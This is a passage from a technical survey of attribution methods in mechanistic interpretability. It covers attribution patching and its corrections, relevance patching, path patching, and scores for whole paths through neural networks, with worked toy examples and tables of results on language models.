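As with gradient times activation, the estimate for h1 is twice the true change because the target's ReLU keeps t from falling below zero. The edge scores separate the two opposite effects of x2, which are combined in x2's own score.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared edge scores with the effects of real patching in a language model. The correlation was fairly weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were on average about twice the true effects. For the edge with the most exaggerated score, the researchers moved the activation gradually towards its reference value. The effect levelled off along the way, so the estimate based on the initial slope was too large, much as it is for h1.

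### Saturated attention and offsetting effects

Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to shortlist units, then patching those units to check them. The check removes units with exaggerated scores, but it cannot recover a unit that attribution patching wrongly left out. They found two common reasons for such omissions.

A gradient estimate of a patch's effect can be far too small, for example when attention is saturated. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and the first has a score 6 higher than the second. Its attention weight is then 0.998. If patching the query removes the difference, the weight falls to 0.5. But the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.015, because the weight's slope with respect to the score difference is 0.0025 before the patch.

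The corrected method recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For each patched query or key, it multiplies the resulting change in attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other reason is that a unit's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers can cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimated total is 0.01, and the unit drops far down the ranking.

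To counter this, Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recalculates all the scores, and averages their absolute values over the layers. Blocking the layer that carries the offsetting effect makes the direct effect visible. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer. AtP* combines it with the other repair.

In one test on Pythia-12B, GradDrop corrected three especially large omissions among the neurons. Two of these neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which is what cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop was less useful for scores averaged over many text pairs, because the cancellation varied between pairs.

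The tests covered Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most important units with fewer runs than the other fast methods, and the repairs usually helped further. Attribution patching did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated texts. The tests measured how well the method ranked units, not whether it estimated the sizes of their effects correctly. The researchers expect it to work better for neurons and heads than for whole layers, because larger changes are more likely to cross thresholds.

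They also propose a check for units that are still missing. It patches many random groups of the remaining units and compares the average result for groups that include a given unit with the average for groups that do not. This gives a statistical upper limit on the effect of any missed unit, provided that effects roughly add up. Effects do not add up in the five-unit network, where the comparison gives −4.5 for h1 if each hidden unit has an even chance of being in a group, although patching h1 alone changes t by −3.

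### Averaging the gradient over several points

Integrated gradients offer a more general remedy for flat regions. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applied them to edges, in a method called EAP-IG. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes it, the method moves the input embeddings in a straight line from the reference text to the original and averages the gradients along the way. The score of an edge is the change in the source's output multiplied by this average gradient:

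(a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂xᵥ at step k

Here xᵥ is the input of the receiving unit and m is the number of steps. The same m steps serve all the edges.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports that EAP-IG finds more faithful circuits than plain edge attribution patching. It also reports that a circuit can overlap heavily with a previously identified one and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. Earlier studies had often judged their methods by this overlap.

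Moving all the inputs together does not reproduce the effect of patching a single unit. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 2), the target stays active and its derivative with respect to h1 is always 2, so the averaged gradient still gives −6 for h1. Lowering h1 while h2 stays at 1 gives the true value of −3, because the derivative is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which averages to 1. However, this method needs a separate series of steps for every unit. Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that ten steps per attention head would take about 25 days on one GPU for a single task in a model with 8 billion parameters.

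### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang instead add the next term of the Taylor approximation. If δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the unit's activation, the corrected estimate is

(∂L/∂a)·δ + ½·δᵀHδ

A second backward pass gives the new term without computing the whole matrix. For large changes, the researchers divide δ into K smaller steps and apply the correction at each one. Where L is smooth, the remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/K².

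H covers everything between the unit and the output. Correcting with only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function would take less computation, but Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was almost uncorrelated with H (r = 0.04). Using it gave errors above 750 percent, far worse than no correction. Most of the error in attribution patching therefore comes from how the later layers respond.

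The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model has to complete the sentence about Mary and John.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction, one step | Correction, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
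| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too slow |

Five steps nearly remove the error in two of the rows. In Pythia-410M, a single correction doubled the error because the changes in activation were too large for it. All the methods remain inaccurate on the factual tasks. Integrating exactly along a component's own path would leave no error, so either ten steps are too few for these tasks or something else makes the estimates differ from the patching results.

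Zhang and Wang also compute a reliability score by dividing the size of the second-order term by that of the first-order estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 percent of the components, including 89 percent of those with errors above 50 percent. Only 36 percent of the flagged components had errors that large. The score requires the same calculation as the one-step correction, so it is mainly useful for deciding which components need more steps.

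In a search for circuits, attribution patching can underrate important components. In GPT-2, it ranked an attention head that detects repeated names 27th, although the head ranks 7th by true effect. The reliability score flagged the head, and the correction raised it to 12th.

The theory assumes smooth activation functions, so it does not cover the five-unit network. At h1 = 3, the target's second derivative is zero because a ReLU is straight on both sides of its threshold. The correction is therefore zero and the reliability score shows no problem, although the estimate is twice the true value. Taking several steps helps because some fall beyond the threshold. With five steps, the estimate is −3.6.

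*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that a few components account for most of the error in attribution patching, and that each component's error is similar across prompts of the same task. Averaging attribution scores over more prompts will not remove errors that repeat in this way. The method patches a small number of components exactly and uses the measured errors to adjust the estimates for the rest.

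### Relevance patching

Relevance patching keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, write the relevance of a unit as R = a·ρ, so the coefficient ρ is the unit's relevance per unit of activation. The estimated effect of patching is

(a′ − a)·ρ

The method still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. In the five-unit network, using the basic rule leaves the estimates unchanged (h1 is still −6), because that rule's coefficients equal the gradients in a ReLU network. Any improvement in transformers must therefore come from the special rules for parts that are not ReLU or linear layers.

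| Part of the transformer | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Treat the divisor as a constant | Relevance would otherwise vanish |
| Activation function (GELU or SiLU) | Use the ratio of output to input instead of the slope | The two differ, so the slope does not conserve relevance |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants | The input affects the output both directly and through the weights, which breaks conservation |
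| Multiplicative gate | Give each of the two factors half the relevance | Each factor would otherwise receive all of it |

The rules for normalisation and attention come from Ali and colleagues (2022). The other two come from earlier studies of relevance in recurrent and state-space networks. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues published AttnLRP, another set of transformer rules that also covers attention.

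The normalisation rule treats the length that a vector is divided by as a constant. For example, dividing (3, 4) by its length of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the vector would not change this result, so gradient times input gives the two entries scores of 0.384 and −0.384 for the first output, which add up to zero instead of 0.6. If a patch replaces (3, 4) with (5, 0), which has the same length, the first output rises by 0.4, from 0.6 to 1. Keeping the divisor fixed at 5 predicts exactly this rise, while the gradient predicts 0.64. The rule's advantage depends on the two vectors having similar lengths, which Kramár and colleagues consider likely in practice.

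The slope of an activation function can even have the wrong sign. GELU turns an input of −1 into about −0.16, so the ratio of output to input is 0.16, but the slope at that point is −0.08. A patch that raises the input from −1 to 1 raises the output to 0.84. The gradient predicts a fall, while the ratio at least predicts a rise.

Gates multiply two signals. If the signals are 3 and 4, the product is 12. Gradient times input assigns each signal a score of 12, so the scores add up to 24. Halving them restores the correct total of 12.

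### How closely relevance patching matches real patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on the names task, with 100 pairs of prompts in which the two people swap roles. They patched the residual stream and the attention and feed-forward outputs in eight models, and measured how much the difference between the two names' logits changed. The table gives the correlation with real patching, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching.

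| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
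| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

For feed-forward outputs, relevance patching gives good estimates, while those from attribution patching are often useless. The largest gain is in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rises from 0.006 to 0.956. For attention outputs, the gain is usually small because attribution patching already did well, and in GPT-2 Small attribution patching is slightly better. The researchers did not use the attention rule in these tests.

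The largest model, Qwen2-7B, has the weakest results, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.62. This matters more than the near-perfect scores on small models, because patching every unit is least practical in large ones. A high correlation also does not guarantee that the estimated effect sizes are right, because it stays the same if every estimate is off by the same positive factor, and it can depend heavily on a few components with large effects.

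The rules were not tested one at a time, so some of the gain might be available from treating the normalisation divisor as a constant, without the other rules. Nanda had already recommended this for attribution patching.

A second experiment looked for the features that Pythia-70M uses to match verbs to their subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". The features came from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. To judge a set of features C, the researchers kept it and set everything else to its mean. The faithfulness score is

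(L(C) − L(∅)) / (L(M) − L(∅))

where L(M) is the full model's result and L(∅) is the result with everything set to its mean. A score of 1 means that the selected features reproduce the full model's performance.

The features selected by relevance patching were about as faithful as those selected by integrated gradients with ten steps, and selecting them took a fraction of the compute. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. The comparison leaves out the first third of the circuit, where components tend to respond to particular words. Removing the residual stream's reconstruction errors, which the features do not explain, severely damaged performance, so the 100 features are not enough on their own.

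### Choosing neurons by relevance or by activation

Researchers can also use relevance to choose which neurons to test by intervention. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) looked for neurons that LLaMA2-7B needs for one language in particular. They used AttnLRP to calculate each neuron's relevance on many texts in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. They then used kurtosis to select neurons whose relevance was concentrated in a few extreme values in one language, but less so in the others.

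They compared these neurons with the same number of random neurons and with neurons chosen by LAPE, a method based on how often each neuron is active in each language. The table shows the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test in the target language after they set the chosen neurons to zero.

| Target language | No neurons removed | Chosen by relevance | Chosen by activation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
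| English | 0.458 | 0.348 | 0.458 | 0.425 |
| Chinese | 0.347 | 0.331 | 0.341 | 0.317 |
| Vietnamese | 0.372 | 0.223 | 0.383 | 0.360 |

Removing the neurons chosen by activation had almost no effect, and accuracy in Vietnamese rose slightly. This is clear evidence that a neuron can be active mainly in one language without being needed for it. Removing the neurons chosen by relevance did much more damage in English and Vietnamese, but in Chinese it did less damage than removing random neurons. Le and Li nevertheless write that their method did better than both alternatives throughout.

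The evidence that the neurons are specific to a language is weaker. Removing the Vietnamese set lowered accuracy in English to 0.352, almost as far as removing the English set did. Many of the selected neurons may therefore be important for the model in general. Guessing would score 0.25 on these four-option tests, and the original model was not far above that in Chinese or Vietnamese.

Le and Li also removed the same neurons from the chat version of the model without selecting them again. Accuracy in Vietnamese fell from 0.407 to 0.287, so some of these neurons still mattered after further training. Accuracy in Chinese hardly changed. Comparing CRANE with LAPE does not isolate the benefit of relevance, because the two methods also use different statistics to select neurons.

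### Disagreements between interventions

Researchers judge all these estimates against real interventions, but the result of an intervention depends on the replacement value, as the first section explained. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a 2024 study by Miller and colleagues for the finding that changing this value can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. They found a similar effect on GPT-2 Small. For each method's circuit, they kept the selected components and replaced the others with either values from the reference text or zeros. A score of 1 means the circuit fully recovers the behaviour. The last column shows how many of the 15 attention heads in the known circuit were among the method's top components.

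| Method | Others replaced with reference values | Others set to zero | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| EAP-GP (integrates along a curved path) | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| ACDC (removes edges one by one) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |
| IBCircuit (learns a mask) | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
| CD-T (tracks relevant signal forwards) | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |

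EAP-GP ties for first place with reference values but is fifth with zeros, while CD-T moves from fourth to first. CD-T also does well on both tests without finding any of the known heads, since most of its top components are feed-forward blocks. ACDC's result partly reflects the test's fixed circuit size, which does not suit a method that normally determines how many edges to keep.

High scores with reference values are easier to reach than they seem. In the same study's tests on Llama-3.2-1B, circuits kept 371 of 528 components, so most of the model still ran normally. Across six models and two tasks, scores with reference values were all at least 0.91, while scores with zeros ranged from 0.24 to 1.

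The two interventions can lead to opposite conclusions about a circuit. Seth and colleagues looked for the components that make Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. When they set the components outside the circuit to reference values, the circuit recovered 85 percent of the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless requests, but when they used zeros instead, the model's preference shifted towards complying with the harmful ones. The circuit carries the difference between the two kinds of request, but it cannot produce a refusal without the background activity of the other components.

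A method can also do well on one target and badly on another. GIM is designed to find faithful sets of edges, as measured by the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a fixed set of tasks released in 2025. When Zhang and Wang used GIM to estimate the effects of single components, it did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Their own correction, which targets single components, also improved results on the benchmark's faithfulness measures.

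### Compensation by other units

Even an accurate patching result can understate what a unit does, because later units may compensate when it changes. McGrath and colleagues described this problem in 2023, and Kramár and colleagues also discuss it. Suppose that h1 = 3 and that the output is h1 + b, where b = ReLU(2 − h1) is a backup unit. Then b is 0, and the output of 3 comes entirely from h1. Setting h1 to 0 raises b to 2, so the output falls only from 3 to 2.

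Activation patching therefore gives h1 an effect of −1, while its direct effect, with b held at its original value, is −3. Attribution patching also gives −3, because b is silent on the original input and so has no gradient. This is three times the effect that activation patching measures, which makes it too large for someone who plans to remove h1, but it correctly describes what produced the response on the original input.

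Direct effects alone are not enough to find a pathway. A unit that acts only through other units has no direct effect, however much the response depends on it. In a language model, such units include every unit at an earlier position in the text, since the prediction comes from the last position.

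## Contributions of whole paths, 2020 to 2026

Large effects along different paths can cancel in a unit's score. In the five-unit network, integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) give x2 a score of only 1, because x2 adds 4 to the response through h1 and subtracts 3 through h2. Since 2020, a small group of methods has scored such paths directly.

One usually cannot work out path scores from unit scores. The five-unit network is an exception because x1 feeds only h1, so its path must carry its whole score of 2. Since h1 has a total of 6, the path from x2 through h1 must carry 4. If x1 also fed h2, the same unit scores would fit infinitely many sets of path scores, one for each value of c:

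| | Through h1 | Through h2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 − c | c | 2 |
| x2 | 4 + c | −3 − c | 1 |
| Total | 6 | −3 | 3 |

In larger networks, unit scores leave the contributions of far more paths undetermined. Two layers of 128 neurons have 256 unit scores, but a path can pass through any of 16,384 pairs of neurons.

### The contribution of a path

The contribution of a path is the product of the derivatives along it, averaged over the line from the baseline to the input and multiplied by the change in the input. For a path from input i through units u₁, u₂, …, uₘ to the target t, it is

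C = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂u₁/∂xᵢ)·(∂u₂/∂u₁)·…·(∂t/∂uₘ) dα

In the example, h2 switches on halfway along the line, so the product for its path changes there.

| Path | Product, first half | Product, second half | Change in input | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → t | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| x2 → h1 → t | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| x2 → h2 → t | 0 | −3 | 2 | −3 |

Since the derivative for each input is a sum over paths, the contributions of the paths that start at one input add up to its integrated gradients. Likewise, the contributions of the paths through one hidden unit add up to its conductance. The contributions of all the paths therefore add up to the change in the response, which is 3 here.

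A path's score cannot be found by multiplying the averaged scores of its connections, because the derivatives have to be multiplied at each point on the line before averaging. Suppose a path has two connections, one with a derivative of 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, and the other with a derivative of 0 on the first half and 1 on the second. The product is 0 everywhere, so the path contributes nothing, but each derivative averages 1/2, and multiplying the averages would give 1/4.

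### Subject and verb in a recurrent network

*Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) used this measure to study how a language model chooses between "run" and "runs". The model was an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory, called the cell state, from each word to the next. Components called gates control what enters and leaves the memory.

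The target was the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. For the baseline, the researchers replaced the subject's word vector with the midpoint between its singular and plural vectors, so the contributions measure only the effect of the subject's grammatical number. They also treated each gate or memory vector as a single node, which kept the number of paths small enough to list.

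The same path had the largest positive contribution in every reported sentence structure. It runs from the subject into the first layer's memory and then into the second layer's, where it stays until the model predicts the verb. The table shows its share of all positive contributions.

| Between subject and verb | Number of paths | Share, singular subjects | Share, plural subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
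| Nothing | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| Prepositional phrase | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
| Prepositional phrase and adverb | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model handles agreement mainly through this path and that the others are insignificant by comparison. Three percent is a large share for one path among 41,561. But in the longer sentences, at least 90 percent of the positive contribution came through other paths, so this path is far from a full explanation.

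The paths help explain the model's mistakes. In "the boys behind the tree", the singular noun "tree" can mislead a model into choosing "runs". Such a noun did not change the share of the subject's path, but it made a negative contribution along an equivalent path of its own. The model can therefore choose the wrong verb even though the subject's grammatical number still reaches the output.

The researchers tested the paths by fixing selected nodes at their average values and measuring how often the model still preferred the correct verb (guessing would give 50 percent).

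| What still varies with the sentence | Prepositional phrase | Prepositional phrase and adverb |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87% | 96% |
| Only the subject's path | 70% | 69% |
| Everything except the subject's path | 51% | 55% |
| Everything except the other noun's path | 93% | 99% |

Blocking the subject's path brings accuracy close to chance, while blocking the other noun's path improves accuracy. With the subject's path alone, accuracy is clearly above chance but well below the full model's, so the path is only partly sufficient. Fixing a node stops every path through it, so the test blocks more than one path. This probably explains why accuracy falls so much when the blocked path has at most 10 percent of the positive contribution.

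Lu and colleagues divided the leading path among the 650 neurons of the second layer's memory, and two neurons stood out. An earlier ablation study had found the same two, but had linked one to singular subjects and the other to plural ones. In the path analysis, both neurons had high scores for both kinds of subject. The researchers suggest that the ablation study got a different result because it set activations to zero, which may not represent a neutral grammatical number.

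### Patterns of paths in BERT

A transformer has too many paths to list even when each node is a whole vector. For sentences of just over ten words, BERT has at least a million paths between word positions, and at least 10¹¹ if attention heads are counted separately. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) therefore scores patterns. A pattern specifies some of the nodes and includes every path through them. Its influence is the product of the derivatives between successive specified nodes, averaged over the line from the baseline to the input.

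Their search narrows the pattern one layer at a time:

1. Start with only an input word and the target, so the pattern includes every path between them.
2. In the next layer, add the word position that gives the pattern the most influence.
3. Repeat until the pattern specifies one position in every layer.
4. For each step between layers, choose either one attention head or the skip connection around the heads.

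For words that count against the correct answer, the search looks for the most negative influence instead.

About 75 percent of the chosen connections were skip connections. Much of the influence therefore stayed at the same word position from layer to layer, which attention weights alone do not show. On the grammar tasks, the final patterns contained only one or two millionths of all paths but accounted for 14 to 21 percent of the positive influence. On a sentiment task with a larger version of BERT, the patterns accounted for only 1 percent.

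To test the patterns, the researchers kept only the selected word positions in each layer and set the rest to zero. The table shows the model's accuracy on subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and sentiment.

| Positions kept | Subject and verb | Reflexives, number | Reflexives, gender | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96–100% | 83% | 73% | 92% |
| Influence patterns | 96–100% | 98% | 99% | 97% |
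| Highest conductance | 88–93% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Highest attention weights | 49–63% | 56% | 65% | 47% |
| Random | 55–60% | 55% | 56% | 52% |

The patterns do better than the alternatives, but their accuracy on reflexives is suspiciously high. The full model chose the right gender in 73 percent of cases, and the reduced model in 99 percent. This can happen because the test kept only the patterns of words that favour the correct answer, so the correct answer had already influenced which patterns were kept. The result shows that a few positions can produce the right answer, but not that they reproduce what the full model does.

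The more detailed patterns, which also specify heads and skip connections, reached between 56 and 89 percent. Replacing their skip connections with all the attention heads at the same points reduced this to between 48 and 58 percent, so the heads could not substitute for the skip connections.

The search can miss strong paths that cancel. If paths with contributions of 10 and −9 pass through one position, their sum is 1, and the search chooses a position with a single path of 2 instead. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best pattern and that choosing one position per layer misses information spread over several positions.

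### Path patching

Path patching measures a path's effect by intervention. Activation patching replaces a unit's value for every later unit, while path patching replaces it only along chosen paths. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used it to find the circuit in GPT-2 small for the sentence about Mary and John. To measure the effect of one attention head on a later unit, the method works as follows:

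1. Run the model on the original text and on a reference text, and save the activations.
2. Run the original text again with the earlier head at its reference value and all other heads fixed at their original values. Record the value that the later unit would take.
3. Run the original text once more with the later unit set to the recorded value, and measure the change in the output.

The feed-forward blocks can change in step 2, so the result includes routes through them but excludes routes through other heads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) then generalised the method. According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, the general version treats the network as an arbitrary computational graph and can patch any number of paths.

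In the five-unit network, h1 feeds only the target, so patching the path x2 → h1 → t is the same as patching the edge from x2 to h1. The patch lowers the target's weighted sum from 3 to −1, but the ReLU stops t at zero, so the response falls by only 3. The path's contribution is 4 because the target stays active along the whole line from the baseline.

The table also shows the effect of restoring each path alone, starting from the baseline, and the Shapley values with the three paths as players.

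| Path | Contribution | Fall in t when patched | Rise in t when restored alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → t | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| x2 → h1 → t | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.17 |
| x2 → h2 → t | −3 | −3 | 0 | −1.83 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Path contributions add up to the response, as do Shapley values, although the two methods divide it differently. Patching effects, like the effects of ablating units, need not add up to it.

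Liu and colleagues compare the measures on a network that computes a + b − a·b. Two paths share the product term, so patching either one removes the whole product, and restoring only one adds none of it. Path contribution and the Shapley value both assign half of the product to each path. They agree on this network because its output is linear in each path's own copy of the input. The five-unit network does not meet this condition because of the threshold at t.

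### Walk relevance and the normalised relevance measure

Relevance propagation can also score whole paths, which its literature calls walks. The idea comes from work on graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules by passing information between neighbouring atoms in each layer. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. Walk relevance identified a nitro group together with the neighbouring carbon ring as strong evidence, while scores for single atoms did not show that the atoms matter in combination.

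Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, extend walk relevance to any set of neurons in any architecture. Their rules resemble those of probability, except that relevance can be negative. The relevance of a full walk is a product of shares:

R(n₀, n₁, …, n_L) = R(n₀|n₁)·R(n₁|n₂)·…·R(n_{L−1}|n_L)·R(n_L)

Here R(i|j) is the share of neuron j's relevance that goes to neuron i. Under the basic rule, it equals aᵢ·wᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖ·wₖⱼ. The sum leaves out the bias, so each neuron's shares add up to 1, and so do the relevances of all the walks. In the five-unit network, this gives the following joint relevances.

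| | h1 | h2 | Total for the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| x2 | 4/3 | −1 | 1/3 |
| Total for the hidden unit | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The totals are the marginal relevances of single units. Multiplying every entry by the response of 3 gives 2, 4 and −3 for the three walks, the same as their path contributions. The two measures can differ in other cases, because walk relevance uses only the activations on the input, while path contribution depends on the whole line from the baseline to the input.

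Conditional relevance is the joint relevance divided by a marginal, but it does not behave like a conditional probability when cancellation is strong. Of the relevance that passes through h1, the share from x2 is (4/3)/2 = 2/3, which is easy to interpret. However, the share of x2's relevance that passes through h1 is (4/3)/(1/3) = 4, or 400 percent, and the share through h2 is −300 percent. If the weight from h2 to the target were −4, the two walks from x2 would cancel and its marginal relevance would be 0. The framework then defines the conditional relevances as 0, although both walks are strong.

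### Adding up walks without listing them

The relevance of a set of neurons is a sum over all the walks through them, and there could be far too many walks to list. Xiong and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that walk relevance has the same form as the probability of a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the previous one. Message passing, a standard method for such chains, avoids listing the walks by using the identity a·b + a·c = a·(b + c). Like backpropagation, it adds up what reaches each neuron before passing it on, so computation grows linearly with the number of layers instead of exponentially.

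Concept relevance propagation restricts the sum to chosen units in one hidden layer by setting the relevance of the others to zero. The new framework can do this in several layers at once.

Normalisation matters when inputs enter the network at different depths. In 2026, Xiong and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 100-step sequences in which only step 80 determined the answer. Step 80 received by far the most relevance when shares were normalised, but without normalisation, relevance exploded in the early steps. This happened because they used the αβ rule with α = 1.5 and β = 0, which creates relevance at every layer. A rule that already conserves relevance would not have this problem.

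### Tests on VGG-16

To test joint relevance, Xiong and colleagues removed sets of neurons from two layers, separately and together. If f is the original output, f₁ and f₂ are the outputs with one set removed, and f₁₂ is the output with both removed, the joint contribution is

f − f₁ − f₂ + f₁₂

The table shows how well several scores correlate with this quantity. The small network classifies handwritten digits, and the VGG-16 results are averages over 100 photographs. The clusters are groups of image positions with similar activations.

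| Score | Small network, pairs of neurons | VGG-16, pairs of channels | VGG-16, pairs of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Sum of the separate relevances | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Effect of removing both sets | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Sum of activations | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Joint relevance is clearly better than the alternatives for pairs of channels but only slightly better for clusters. The alternatives are also weak baselines, because none of them is designed to measure what passes through both sets. A comparison with path patching or path contribution would have been more informative. For sets of three neurons in the small network, including one input pixel, the correlation for joint relevance fell to 0.45, while the correlations for the alternatives were close to zero.

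The joint contribution is itself an imperfect standard. For x2 and h1 in the five-unit network, it is 3 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 1, although the path between them contributes 4. Removing h1 silences the target, so also removing x2 makes no difference. The joint contribution therefore equals the total effect of x2, which includes its inhibition through h2. Without the ReLU at the target, the joint contribution would be 4.

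On a photograph of a bird, the pair of channels with the highest joint relevance in two late layers highlighted the head, and on a photograph of whales, the leading pair highlighted the fins. Ordinary relevance maps did not separate these details. The analysis used the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers, so it could not find inhibition there.

### Searching for the strongest paths

Complete Path Contribution, which Liu and colleagues describe in a 2026 preprint, calculates a path's contribution with the same formula as influence paths. It defines the contribution of any subnetwork as the sum of its paths' contributions, so if each path belongs to exactly one of several subnetworks, the subnetworks' contributions add up to the change in the response. Setting the derivatives outside a subnetwork to zero in the backward pass gives its contribution without listing its paths.

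Finding the strongest individual paths is harder. If each score were a product of derivatives at a single point, taking logarithms would turn the products into sums, and standard algorithms for finding the longest routes through a graph would work. But a path contribution adds up products from many points on the line, so this shortcut fails. Liu and colleagues instead use a best-first search, which always explores the most promising partial path next:

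1. For each unit and each point on the line, find the largest absolute product of derivatives on any route from the unit to the target. A single backward pass per point is enough.
2. Give each input an upper limit on the contribution of any path that starts there.
3. Take the partial path with the highest limit, extend it to every unit in the next layer, and calculate new limits. A completed path gets its exact absolute contribution instead.
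4. When a completed path has the highest value of all, return it. Nothing left can beat it, because every remaining path has a limit no higher than this value.
5. Continue until the search has returned k paths.

In the example, one point on each half of the line is enough. For x2, the largest product is 2 on the first half, through h1, and 3 in absolute value on the second half, through h2. Since x2 changes by 2, its limit is 2·(½·2 + ½·3) = 5. The limit for x1 is 2. The search therefore extends x2 first and finds two paths, whose contributions are 4 and 3 in absolute value. It returns them in that order without extending x1. The limit of 5 is higher than either path's contribution because it combines the largest product from each half.

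In the 12-layer network from the first section, the search found the strongest 100,000 of about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths in 11 minutes on a laptop. However, the search has no useful worst-case guarantee, and it may have to explore an enormous number of partial paths if the limits are far above the true contributions. Memory is already a problem, since the 12-layer search needed 80 GB at its peak. The researchers estimate that a single matrix of derivatives for GPT-2 small would need 2.5 terabytes, so searching a language model neuron by neuron would require a different implementation.

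The search is much more efficient than following the strongest neurons or connections. In a network with three hidden layers, following the strongest connections required examining about 100 times as many paths as requested, and following the strongest neurons required examining about 10,000 times as many.

In the same network, fewer than 0.1 percent of paths accounted for half of the output, compared with about 1 percent of the connections in a layer and almost 10 percent of the neurons. But the network has 1.6 billion paths, and 0.1 percent of them is 1.6 million, so a description this sparse can still be far too long for a person to read.

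### An active neuron with little net effect

Liu and colleagues used path contributions to examine a neuron in the first hidden layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. On images of most digits, the neuron lowers the score for "3". On images of a 3, it is active but contributes almost nothing to that score. Its conductance cannot show whether its paths to the output are all weak or whether strong ones cancel.

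The neuron has 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths to the score. On images of a 3, the paths' positive and negative contributions almost cancelled, though each was about as large as in cases where the neuron had a strong net effect. This neuron is not typical, because the researchers had looked for one that was often active and important but whose activation was a poor predictor of its contribution.

They therefore also measured cancellation for every neuron in the first layer, across all 100 combinations of digit and output score. They divided the total size of the positive and negative contributions by the size of the net contribution. This ratio was about three times as high for paths as for the neuron's connections to the next layer, and networks trained from three different starting points gave nearly the same distribution. The finding is the size of the increase, since some increase was inevitable: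 splitting a sum into smaller parts can reveal cancellation but never remove it. In other cases, the net effect was small because all the paths were weak.

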